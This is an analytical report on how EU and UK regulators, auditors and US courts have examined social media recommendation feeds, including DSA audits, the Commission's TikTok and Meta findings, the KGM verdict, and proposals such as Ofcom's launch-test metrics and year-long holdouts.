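Nineteen services went through the first round of DSA audits in 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Ernst & Young (EY) audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, the only one of these firms outside the Big Four accounting groups.

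The auditors mostly relied on the companies' own definitions of the Act's terms. The table shows some of the definitions collected in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*.

| Platform | "Main parameters" of a recommender | "Directly and easily accessible" controls |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | None listed | Intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points |
| Pinterest | The most significant criteria for choosing what to suggest | A pop-up at first, then two clicks through the settings |
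| Snapchat | The primary factors that determine the output | Visible, and available to all users |
| TikTok | Broad categories of signals | Reachable from the feed or by intuitive clicks, with part of the definition redacted |
| YouTube and X | None given | None given |

These differences affect what users learn. TikTok's three categories were information about the user, the content and the interaction, but a user who reads that the feed uses "interaction information" can't tell whether it rewards comments or viewing time. Pinterest's definition of accessible controls is much easier to test than Snapchat's because an auditor can count clicks.

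Meta and its auditor, EY, agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit report where EY rejected one of Meta's definitions. He argues that an auditor who accepts the company's reading of the law checks compliance with that reading instead of the law. For example, critics say that Facebook's option without profiling doesn't stay on after a user chooses it, but EY did not mention this as a problem.

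The tests also varied widely, even among audits by the same firm, EY. For YouTube, EY confirmed that the user controls had an effect by comparing recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. For Pinterest, it read documentation and code. For Facebook, it interviewed managers, inspected documents and looked at a sample change to a recommender.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute considered EY's audit of YouTube the strongest at checking outcomes, whereas Holznagel used it as his main example of failure. Both judgements are fair because they concern different duties. EY tested whether YouTube's controls worked, but on systemic risk it mainly checked how YouTube had carried out its assessment. It inspected YouTube's scoring criteria and thresholds, apparently without asking whether they were right or making its own estimate of the risks.

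EY also declined to give assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may not consistently work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. The possibility that an algorithm doesn't work as intended is a reason to test it, and EY's wording leaves readers unsure what a positive opinion on a recommender covers. A limited disclaimer is understandable, since no auditor could guarantee every recommendation.

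The auditors used ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than historical financial accounts. It provides for five ways of gathering evidence: inspecting records, watching a procedure, questioning staff, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure. These techniques test a control at one moment, so Srba considers them a poor fit for ranking models that keep learning from new data.

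Relying on a company's explanations for its recommendations is also risky. Srba cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether each video had an explanation would have missed these false ones.

### The duties auditors left out

The first audits were weakest on the matters that most concerned regulators. EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. Both groups included the main provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. EY said the Commission was investigating the same matters and might find evidence that contradicted EY's conclusions, although it also said Facebook had cooperated fully.

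Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act. An auditor's caution is understandable, because a regulator could publicly contradict its opinion a few months later. But if every investigation suspends the audit, the most suspect feeds get the least outside scrutiny during the investigation, which may take years.

FTI, by contrast, examined X's handling of systemic risk even though the Commission was also investigating it, and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. But FTI's audit omitted duties for which it had too little evidence, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that FTI cut back its planned tests of X's recommender disclosures and non-profiled option because the necessary experts weren't available. FTI was more willing to criticise its client than the other auditors were, but it tested less of the recommender than EY did at YouTube.

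### Did the second round do better?

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in presenting them as useful, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
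| Individual duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages for individual duties exclude cases in which the auditor reached no conclusion, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor rates 100 duties and finds 72 positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. The next year nothing improves, but because of new investigations the auditor reaches no conclusion on five of the negative duties and five of those with comments. Of the remaining 90, 80% are positive, 13% positive with comments and 7% negative, which is close to the improvement KPMG reports. There is no evidence that this happened, and some platforms surely did improve, but the percentages alone can't show how much. Four of the services in the second round were also new, so the two rounds don't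 cover the same group.

Auditors treated investigations inconsistently in the second round too. They gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because so many investigations were under way. X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although every individual rating it gave was positive or positive with comments. Under the report published by X (2025), X was also responsible for determining which duties applied to it. The ratings don't show whether X had improved since FTI's critical first audit or its new audit was less demanding.

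No platform received a negative opinion on Article 27 or 38 in the second round, though KPMG found that companies still explained too little about how they weight their parameters. Both articles concern disclosure and choice, so a feed can comply with them and still disrupt teenagers' sleep.

### What companies report about risk

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) shows that platforms' own risk assessments are difficult to compare. Companies generally rate how severe and how likely a risk is, but on different scales. Snapchat uses three levels of severity, Pinterest four, and TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X five, so a severity of 3 is the maximum at Snapchat but the midpoint at TikTok. Google's 2024 report used no scale.

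Most companies rate each risk twice, before and after accounting for their safety measures. In 2024 Facebook initially placed child sexual abuse material in tier 5, hate speech in tier 4 and intellectual property violations in tier 2. After accounting for its safety measures, it placed all three in tier 2. To check these ratings, an outsider would need to know how often people saw each kind of content with and without the measures. Meta's integrity holdouts, which delay enforcement on a small sample of content, could provide some of that information.

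The European Board is supposed to bring the companies' reports together each year, identify the most prominent recurring risks and describe best practices for reducing them. Its second report, published in July 2026, warns that recommenders designed to maximise engagement may encourage addiction-like use even when none of the content is harmful, and that they could create feedback loops that repeatedly expose people to, for example, unrealistic beauty standards. Some companies acknowledge these feedback loops. The fashion retailer Zalando told regulators that greater use lets its system personalise more accurately, which can expose people repeatedly to the same style ideals.

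This officially recognizes the taste loop but doesn't measure it. The European Board for Digital Services collected what companies and civil society groups had reported, and explicitly left out any overview of harm that had already happened. It didn't identify any measure as a good or best practice, because the Act is still at an early stage. The Board warned that companies may adopt a measure because it is cheap, and that screen-time tools don't necessarily work just because several platforms offer them. Its caution is sensible, but after two reports it still hasn't told companies which changes to a recommender reduce harm.

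Watolla made similar criticisms of the Board's first report, from November 2025. She said it largely compiled other people's findings, without clearly linking claims to sources or assessing which risks were most common. The second report has a long annex of studies and groups its measures by type of service, which helps, but it still attributes most points to "some providers" or "some CSOs" (civil society organisations). Her objection that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised seems mistaken. The sentence she quotes excludes such risks, and the second report repeats that sentence just after distinguishing the risk of harm from actual harm.

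### The dispute over systemic risk

The Act lists kinds of systemic risk but doesn't define the term. PPC Land reports the objection that this exposes enforcement to political pressure and to bargaining with the companies. PPC Land also notes that it isn't settled whether a company must assess the whole service, one recommender or the advertising system.

*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that a precise definition of risk wouldn't remove the disagreement, because people can identify a risk only in light of interests they want to protect. In the 2023 experiment on X, for example, switching on the algorithm moved people's political views in a conservative direction. Regulators might measure that shift precisely and still disagree about whether it was a harm to public debate or ordinary persuasion.

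Disinformation has become an established risk without a definition. Articles 34 and 35 don't mention it, but most people who work on the Act treat it as one of the main systemic risks, and the Commission's first guidelines on mitigation dealt with it. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* traces this agreement to years of work by researchers, journalists, politicians and campaigners, who still disagree about how common disinformation is and how much it affects people. The same process could establish "addictive design" as a risk, or leave out a risk that no well-funded group has taken up.

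The vagueness also worries people who fear censorship. A US House Judiciary Committee report argued that the Act pushes platforms to remove lawful speech, a claim a Commission spokesperson called "complete nonsense". European civil society groups had a related concern in 2023, when a commissioner urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content at the start of the war in Gaza. For ranking, the concern is stronger when a regulator objects to particular opinions than when it objects to autoplay or endless scrolling.

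Critics also want quantitative evidence. The Knight-Georgetown Institute was struck by how little the audits discussed platform data, such as the inputs and weights of ranking models or tests of whether users could find the controls. Some groups told the European Board that companies should publish A/B test results for features linked to systemic risks. Large platforms run thousands of these tests a year, so much of the evidence already exists and would take little work to collect.

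Simple totals wouldn't be enough, as the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* points out for content moderation. It recommends precision (the share of flagged posts that break a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that are flagged). The bait detector in the earlier example had high recall but low precision, and reporting only the total number of demoted posts would have revealed neither.

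Another concern is that platforms pay their auditors. Srba warns of "audit capture", in which auditors go easy on platforms they depend on financially, and mentions rotating audit firms or funding auditors publicly as alternatives. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, also wants funding that isn't tied to what platforms demand. The first round of audits only partly supports this concern, since FTI criticised X even though X paid it. But a platform that can choose its auditor can pick a milder one next time, which gives every audit firm a reason to soften its criticism.

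### Can standards form through repetition?

Some weaknesses of the first round may have come from inexperience. Compact notes that the final audit rules appeared during the first audit year, so platforms had little time to prepare. Holznagel (2025) warns against inferring a weak risk assessment from a weak published report, because companies have to publish only the results, and the work behind them may be better. Regulators can check by requesting the supporting documents, but the public can't.

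The more ambitious defence is that the cycle itself will produce standards. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that companies, auditors, regulators and outside groups need some freedom to try different approaches at first, and can then agree on the best ones. For example, other auditors could copy EY's before-and-after test at YouTube. Holznagel also sees some value in auditors interpreting the law differently, since disagreement between informed parties could eventually lead to consensus. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* summarises research on other kinds of risk regulation, which supports the idea that people who apply the same vague rules year after year can form a shared understanding of them.

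This is plausible, but repetition can also entrench a bad standard. The platforms supply most of the data and wrote many of the first definitions, and next year's auditor will find it easier to reuse a definition than to dispute it. Holznagel therefore wants regulators to reject the weak practices of the first round before they become normal.

The Commission has begun to do this for risk assessments. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu, partly because the company had relied on general information about its sector instead of evidence from its own service. If the Commission applied the same standard to feeds, a social media company would have to show how its own recommender affects its users instead of citing general research on screen time.

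## What have regulators and courts found about feed design?

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the Digital Services Act. The finding is provisional, and TikTok can contest it before any decision. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere that had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

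### The alleged rabbit hole

The alleged loop starts when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos on a topic such as weight loss. TikTok's system treats this as interest and recommends more of them, which the person may then watch too. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* lists the harms the Commission fears from repeated exposure, including anxiety, lower self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders.

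This resembles the taste loop but doesn't assume that the videos change what the person likes. Someone might watch them out of worry, and the system would still count the viewing time as interest. The Commission does have to assume that a long run of such videos is more harmful than a few.

Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. An official said the harm comes from chains of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos. Each video is acceptable on its own, so removing rule-breaking videos can't prevent this harm, and the case is therefore about how TikTok ranks videos.

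Martin reports that investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they had enough information without access to the exact algorithm. This is reasonable for showing that a feed repeats a topic, which only requires counting the recommended videos on that topic. To show that viewing time causes the repetition, investigators would need more evidence, such as results from test accounts that differ only in viewing time. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

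### Why the Commission thinks the safeguards fail

TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission's provisional view is that the company didn't analyse them properly and that its safeguards don't work.

One safeguard, which TikTok calls "dispersion", mixes other topics into the feed. The Commission says that this doesn't reduce similar videos enough. For example, a hypothetical rule against showing more than two weight-loss videos in a row would still allow a feed to repeat a pattern of two weight-loss videos and one on another topic, so 200 out of 300 videos would be about weight loss.

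According to the Commission, the "not interested" button has a different weakness because the system gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. Suppose a feed gives a video one point for every ten seconds it expects the user to watch, and takes off one point if the user has tapped "not interested" on that topic. Ten more seconds of expected viewing would then cancel out the tap.

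| Invented video | Expected viewing | Score before the tap | Score after the tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 40 seconds | 4 | 3 |
| Cookery | 20 seconds | 2 | 2 |

The weight-loss video still ranks first. Officials also said that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The button could stop working because its penalty fades over time, or because the user occasionally watches another weight-loss video, which raises the system's estimate of their interest.

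TikTok may have much better evidence on its safeguards than the Commission does. Martin describes an internal review, obtained by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. That group included Chase Nasca, who was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022. He had watched a series of videos about sadness and suicide. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from TikTok.

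Control groups are the standard way to find out whether a safeguard works, and one death isn't enough to tell whether this safeguard would have made a difference. But 10% of TikTok's users is many millions of people, far more than are needed to test exposure. Meta's integrity holdouts are smaller and exclude the most severe violations.

TikTok rejected the November finding. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok could support the claim about control by publishing how many similar videos people see in the weeks before and after they tap "not interested" on one.

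### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The European Commission issued preliminary findings on "addictive design" against TikTok in February 2026 and against Meta, over Facebook and Instagram, in July. Both cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new content puts users on "autopilot" and can lead to compulsive use.

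| | TikTok, February 2026 | Meta, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the company allegedly disregarded | Minors' use at night, and how often people open the app | Teenagers' use at night |
| Alleged weakness of time limits | Users can easily dismiss them | Users can easily dismiss them |
| Alleged weakness of parental controls | Parents need time and skill to set them up | Parents need time and skill to set them up |
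| Changes to scrolling and breaks | Disable infinite scroll over time, and add effective breaks, including at night | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and add effective breaks |
| Change to ranking | "Adapt" the recommender | Make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |

TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly, and promised to challenge it by every available means. Meta said the Commission had overlooked Teen Accounts, introduced after the investigation began, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day.

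In its reply, Meta described what parents can do but not how many do it. Duffy, in *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*, also cites a report by researchers at New York University and Northeastern University, who found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools either didn't work or were too hard for a young person to find. The researchers criticised how easily teenagers can dismiss the time reminders. Meta answered that the reminders work as intended because they leave the choice to the teenager. Meta's standard is whether a reminder appears on time, while the Commission wants to know whether people use the app less after seeing it.

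In both cases, the Commission mainly alleges that the company failed to assess and reduce a risk, so it doesn't have to prove how much harm a feature caused. It can point to a figure the company should have considered but didn't. It also cites scientific research on compulsive use, and for TikTok it drew on internal data and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. But research on scrolling in general can't show how much of TikTok's night-time use comes from infinite scroll and how much from good recommendations.

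The proposed remedies are harder to justify than the demand for a better assessment. The DSA requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, but it doesn't ban autoplay or infinite scroll. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the Meta finding has a contestable legal basis and is better understood as a strategic and symbolic act. The request for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender is also vague, because Meta could reduce the ranking weight of a comment by 1% and claim to have complied. The Commission's demand of TikTok in November was more specific because it named viewing time.

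In another preliminary finding from July, this one on minors' accounts, the European Commission said that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the For You feed. TikTok could remove those videos before ranking without changing its scoring formula, but it would need to know which creators are minors.

None of these findings is a final decision. According to StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, the Commission opened its TikTok proceedings in February 2024 and by November 2026 had closed only the part on advertising transparency, where TikTok made binding commitments. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

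### X's fine was not about ranking

The case against X is further along. In December 2025, the Commission issued X the first fine under the DSA, which Computer Weekly puts at £104 million. The decision concerned X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The ruling on data access could help outsiders study the feed, but the Commission didn't decide whether X's ranking was harmful.

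In January 2026, the Commission extended a separate investigation of X, opened in 2023, to examine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender, including its switch to a system based on Grok. Opening or extending an investigation doesn't establish a breach.

### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts have considered feed design in injury cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the first trial of a claim that social media had harmed an individual. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She alleged that autoplay, notifications and recommendation algorithms had contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and severe body dysmorphia, an obsessive worry about her appearance.

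KGM's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one of them: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds returned to Instagram at four times the rate for rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. The documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and knew it had them, but they don't show that any particular feature made KGM ill.

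The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. The jury found the companies negligent, meaning that they had failed to take reasonable care, although the Free Press Journal describes the verdict as treating the apps as defective products. The jury also found that this negligence was a substantial factor in KGM's harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

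Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what users post, so KGM's lawyers focused on design. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, writing that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independently of its content. She also noted that jurors had been told not to base their decision on content, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*.

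That distinction works well for autoplay, which starts the next video whatever it shows, but less well for ranking systems, which exist to choose content. A claim that Instagram kept KGM scrolling is about design, but a claim that it showed her too many videos about thinness is partly about the videos. The Commission's November case depends on repeated exposure to particular subjects, so an American plaintiff who made the same argument would probably face a stronger Section 230 defence.

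Both companies have appealed. Meta argues that the lawsuit tries to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. An appeals court could overturn the verdict on those grounds without deciding whether the feed harmed KGM.

### Other US cases

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's safety. Later orders raised the total to $942 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* describes the central finding as a failure to protect young users from sexual exploitation, so the case is less relevant to ranking than KGM's. In October, a separate New Mexico case about misleading users, mainly over data privacy, led to a $25 billion penalty. Meta says it will appeal both.

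Most other cases have ended in settlements. In August, Meta settled with nearly every US state. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the amount at $17.1 billion, while The Standard reports up to $18 billion over ten years. Meta also agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram, and $5 billion of the payout depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements. TikTok settled with Alabama in September, but European officials said the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

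The second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, reached jury selection in late October. Meta then settled with the one plaintiff still suing it, and Snap settled with both on 2 November, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The trial therefore produced no verdict on Snapchat or Meta's apps.

A settlement doesn't prove that the allegations were true, because companies also settle to avoid risk. If each of the more than 3,300 cases pending in California's state courts ended with an award like KGM's, the awards would total about $20 billion. Many plaintiffs would presumably win less or lose, but the possible cost gives companies a reason to settle even claims they expect to defeat.

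### What the cases rest on

None of these cases established how much a ranking system affects the health of its users in general.

| Case | Stage by early November 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rabbit holes | Preliminary finding | Inadequate assessment and safeguards, with evidence on what the feed recommends |
| TikTok and Meta, addictive design | Preliminary findings | Inadequate assessment and safeguards for specific design features |
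| X, badges, advertising and data access | Commission decision and fine | Misleading design and lack of transparency |
| X, recommender risks | Investigation opened | Suspected failure to assess and reduce risks |
| KGM against Meta and YouTube | Verdict under appeal | Design features and harm to one person |
| New Mexico against Meta, child safety | Verdict and penalties; Meta plans to appeal | Failure to protect children |
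| US states against Meta | Settlement | Allegations about harm to teenagers |

The KGM jury came closest to deciding whether design caused harm, but it considered one person and a whole set of features. A civil jury also only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not. An engineer can't learn from the KGM verdict whether turning off autoplay would help more than changing the ranking. To find out, a platform could randomly assign users to one change or the other and compare their sleep, mood and use after several months.

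### What could replace viewing time?

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to make recommendations, make its controls easier to use, and test its algorithm regularly. Giving explicit choices priority over viewing time addresses the fault the Commission describes in the "not interested" button, but dropping viewing time altogether is riskier.

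Ranking TikTok videos by predicted likes might not break the loop. If a user liked 10% of weight-loss videos and 6% of cookery videos, the weight-loss videos would still come first. The Commission describes likes as part of the alleged loop, and Facebook's experience with comments shows that active engagement can be a worse guide to value than time spent.

TikTok would also lose a useful negative signal. Someone who swipes away after one second has probably rejected the video, and few people would press a button each time instead. TikTok could keep this signal by letting a short view lower a topic's ranking without letting a long view raise it. People who can't look away from distressing videos would still need another way to see fewer of them, but watching them would no longer lead TikTok to show more.

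Few users touch feed controls, so explicit preferences are scarce. Predicted survey answers, like YouTube's, are another proxy for what users want. Preferences can also conflict with well-being. A teenager with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for more diet videos, and a feed that followed the request could produce the same rabbit hole. The Commission would then have to decide whether it is protecting users' choices or overriding them.

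A stronger "not interested" button could avoid some of this conflict. One tap could limit similar videos to one in 50 in that user's feed for three months, regardless of how long the user watches them. TikTok would still have to decide which videos are similar, and a classifier could easily confuse a video about recovering from an eating disorder with one that encourages it. Users would need to see what the limit covers and be able to lift it.

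Likes are also easier to fake than viewing time, because a click farm can tap a button faster than it can play a video. Creators who now stretch out a story to hold attention might instead ask for likes. TikTok could stop using viewing time but keep closely related signals, such as whether someone finishes a video, replays it or stays for another. To prevent this, a regulator would need to inspect both the data TikTok feeds into its models and the behaviour it trains them to predict.

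The Commission could ask TikTok to try these changes on randomly chosen groups before requiring any of them for everyone. The test should measure how many similar videos people see and how much they use the app late at night, and include a survey of how they feel about the feed. It should also track whether people move to other apps, as some did when researchers gave them chronological feeds in 2020. Even a successful test would not show how creators would respond once the change reached every user.

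The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, is less demanding. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Most large platforms already use other signals too. Unless the final text sets a minimum weight for those signals, a platform could comply by basing 99% of a video's score on engagement and 1% on a survey.

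## What continuous checks could replace full research audits?

If the European Commission made TikTok stop ranking videos by viewing time, the Commission would still have to find out whether the feed had improved and whether the improvement lasted through the next few hundred updates. Outside experiments are too slow and expensive to repeat after every change, but routine checks on the live system could show within days or months that something had got worse.

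In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues propose several continuous checks, including year-long holdouts and published samples of what people see. Ofcom, the UK regulator, already asks platforms in a code of practice to count illegal posts when they test a change to a feed. The table adds two related ideas: publishing A/B test results and logging every ranking change.

| Check | Inputs | Who runs it | How often | What triggers action |
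|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety metrics in launch tests | Confirmed illegal posts, and views of them, in each version of the feed | Platform | Every test of a ranking change | No fixed limit; the platform decides |
| Published A/B test results | Effects on engagement and on measures of harm | Platform, ideally with an auditor looking for omissions | Quarterly would be feasible | No fixed limit |
| Log of ranking changes | What changed, the test result and the decision | Platform | Every change | An alarm from another check |
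| Long holdout | Retention, surveys and harm measures, with and without a year's changes | Platform, with an outside audit | Continuously, with a new group and an audit each year | Bad publicity |
| Disclosure of team metrics and ranking weights | Targets for ranking teams, and the relative importance of each signal | Platform, with an auditor | Whenever they change | Targets that cover only engagement |
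| Public content samples | Widely seen posts, and posts from a typical session | Platform publishes, anyone analyses | Continuously | Outsiders notice a trend |
| User-experience surveys | Answers from a representative sample | Regulator, researchers or platform | Every few months to a year | No fixed limit |

None of these checks includes a numerical limit that would require a company to reverse a change. Operational oversight needs such a limit, but most of the proposals leave it out.

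### Counting illegal posts during launch tests

Ofcom's check closes a gap in UK law. The Online Safety Act requires a new risk assessment only before a significant change. *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (Ofcom, 2024) cites research that some platforms make hundreds of small changes to their recommenders every week. A platform could therefore change its feed a great deal over a year without any single change requiring a new assessment.

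Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of U2U code* covers user-to-user (U2U) services, such as social networks. It recommends that when a platform tests a ranking change on live users, it should count the posts that users complained about during the test and that the platform then judged to be illegal, or to break a company rule that stands in for the law. For each of these posts, the platform should also record impressions (how many times the feed showed the post) and reach (how many different people saw it).

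The number of impressions and the number of people reached both matter. Suppose one illegal video gets 1,000 impressions among 900 people in a feed's old version, and 3,000 impressions among 300 people in the new one. Fewer people see it, but each of them sees it ten times on average. A count of illegal videos would be the same for both versions.

This check's weak point is that it relies on complaints. A ranking system that gets better at matching posts to tastes will show an extremist video mostly to people who sympathise with it, who are the least likely to report it. If nobody reports the video, it never enters the count, and the new version of the system looks safer than the old one. A platform could reduce this problem by also having reviewers check a random sample of posts from both versions.

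The platform must also log each test, with a description of the versions, their safety metrics and the decision on which one to launch. Staff who work on the recommender must consult the log when they plan later changes. But the code doesn't require them to choose the safer version. Ofcom explains that a single test may produce no meaningful result, and that a change that reduces illegal content might increase some other kind of harm.

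Those are good reasons not to act on every test, but they don't justify having no rule. Ofcom could require a platform to pool its results every quarter and explain any clear increase in exposure to illegal posts. As the measure stands, a company may disregard its results, as campaigners including the children's charity NSPCC rightly say.

The measure's scope is also narrow. It covers services with a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm, such as terrorism, hate and intimate image abuse, and only if they already run live tests. It leaves out search results, product recommendations, suggestions of accounts to follow and emergency changes. It also excludes legal content, so it wouldn't cover the weight-loss videos in the TikTok case.

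Exempting companies that don't run tests keeps costs down for small firms. Ofcom estimates that setting up the metrics has a one-off cost of £70,000 to £140,000, and expects most companies to be near or below the lower figure. It based the estimate on an expert's account of a similar metric that took 2,000 hours of work. The exemption also lets a company avoid the check by launching a change untested, but large platforms depend too heavily on tests to do this often.

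Ofcom proposed the testing measure in November 2023. The first codes took effect in March 2025, according to the UK government's explanatory memorandum, *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*. Companies that follow the codes automatically count as complying, but they may use other methods if they can show that these meet the same legal duties. Ofcom announced further measures in November 2026, according to its *Online Safety* (2025), a consultation page that it later updated. One asks certain services to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds, but it must still go through Parliament. The draft consolidated code keeps the testing measure.

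Because the logs are internal, outsiders can't tell whether the measure has stopped a single harmful launch.

### Should platforms publish their tests?

The 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* criticises the final code for not always requiring even the largest and riskiest companies to include product-test results in their risk assessments. The Integrity Institute, a professional group for platform safety workers, similarly argues that good governance depends on how a company tests its systems, defines success and weighs safety against growth.

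Platforms have occasionally disclosed this kind of information voluntarily. In 2020 LinkedIn described how it monitored inequality between users during its product tests, for example in who received job notifications. In 2021 Twitter released details of a large test of how a ranking change affected the spread of political content. But a company that chooses which tests to publish will prefer the flattering ones.

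A regulator could instead require results for every ranking change that reaches users, plus a random sample of the tests that ended without a launch. An auditor could check for omissions by drawing changes at random from the company's software records and looking for each one in the log. If the company had left out 5% of its changes, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one:

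1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Rivals could learn something from these test results, so companies will object that they reveal trade secrets. The regulator could receive the full results immediately and publish a summary six months later that gives the direction and size of each effect but not the code behind it. This would also protect users' privacy, because each result is an average over many people.

A complete log is most useful after something has gone wrong. If minors' exposure to self-harm videos jumps, staff can use the log to list the ranking changes launched in the previous few days, find those that affected minors, and reverse them one at a time. Ofcom advises companies to keep their written compliance records for at least three years, long enough to investigate a problem that surfaces late.

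The UK is also asking for more information before launches. According to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), platforms must tell Ofcom that they have assessed the risks of a significant update before they deploy it, and Ofcom is sending large platforms legally binding requests for information about their recommenders. In May 2026, Ofcom increased its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube because they had failed to explain how they would make their feeds safe for children (Ofcom, 2026). The services with the heaviest duties must publish their first transparency reports by summer 2027, according to Ofcom's *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025). Those reports would be a good place to publish test results.

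### Year-long holdouts

Many companies already run holdouts privately to measure the combined effect of their changes. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep a holdout running at all times, start a new group each year, and publish the combined results.

At the start of the year, the platform would freeze the design of the feed for the holdout group while everyone else received updates. It would compare the two groups on at least three things: how many people still used the service daily after one, six and twelve months; what they reported in surveys or interviews; and measures of harm or benefit, such as well-being or conflict. The comparison would show whether people who received the updates used the app more but were less satisfied. The platform wouldn't have to reveal what the updates were.

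Because the company runs the experiment, it can also rig the result. The holdout group's feed keeps its old design, but the model behind it must keep retraining to recommend new videos. If engineers neglect that model, its recommendations go stale. Satisfaction in the holdout group might then fall from 70% to 66% while staying at 70% for everyone else, and the company could claim that its updates had added four percentage points. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to inspect both recommenders and the make-up of the holdout group every year.

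Holdouts also raise an ethical problem, since people in the control group can miss out on safety changes, as happened at TikTok. Under the proposal, platforms could apply a change to both groups if its specific purpose was to reduce direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, and it didn't increase engagement or revenue. That seems right, but platforms then couldn't use the holdout to tell whether those safety changes worked. They would need a smaller, shorter test with strict limits on how much protection anyone could miss.

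Spillovers are harder to handle because people in the holdout also see what the updates encourage creators to make. A platform could delay its updates for a whole country whose users mostly watch local creators. This would capture some of the creators' response, but with only a few countries to compare, an election in one of them could easily distort the result.

Starting over each year also resets the baseline. If a feed was already bad for people in January, both groups start with it, and the holdout can show only whether it got worse. Keeping a small part of each group for several years would help. Meta and Twitter have both run long holdouts and shared results. Meta's went without advertisements for years and Twitter's went without personalised feeds, so each isolated a single feature rather than a whole year of updates.

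The EU may not need a new law for this. In a guide for EU policymakers, Moehring and colleagues suggest that platforms use holdouts as evidence in their yearly risk assessments, and that the auditors already required by the Digital Services Act check how platforms set up the holdouts. But the Act doesn't mention holdouts, so a company could fairly say it had assessed its risks another way.

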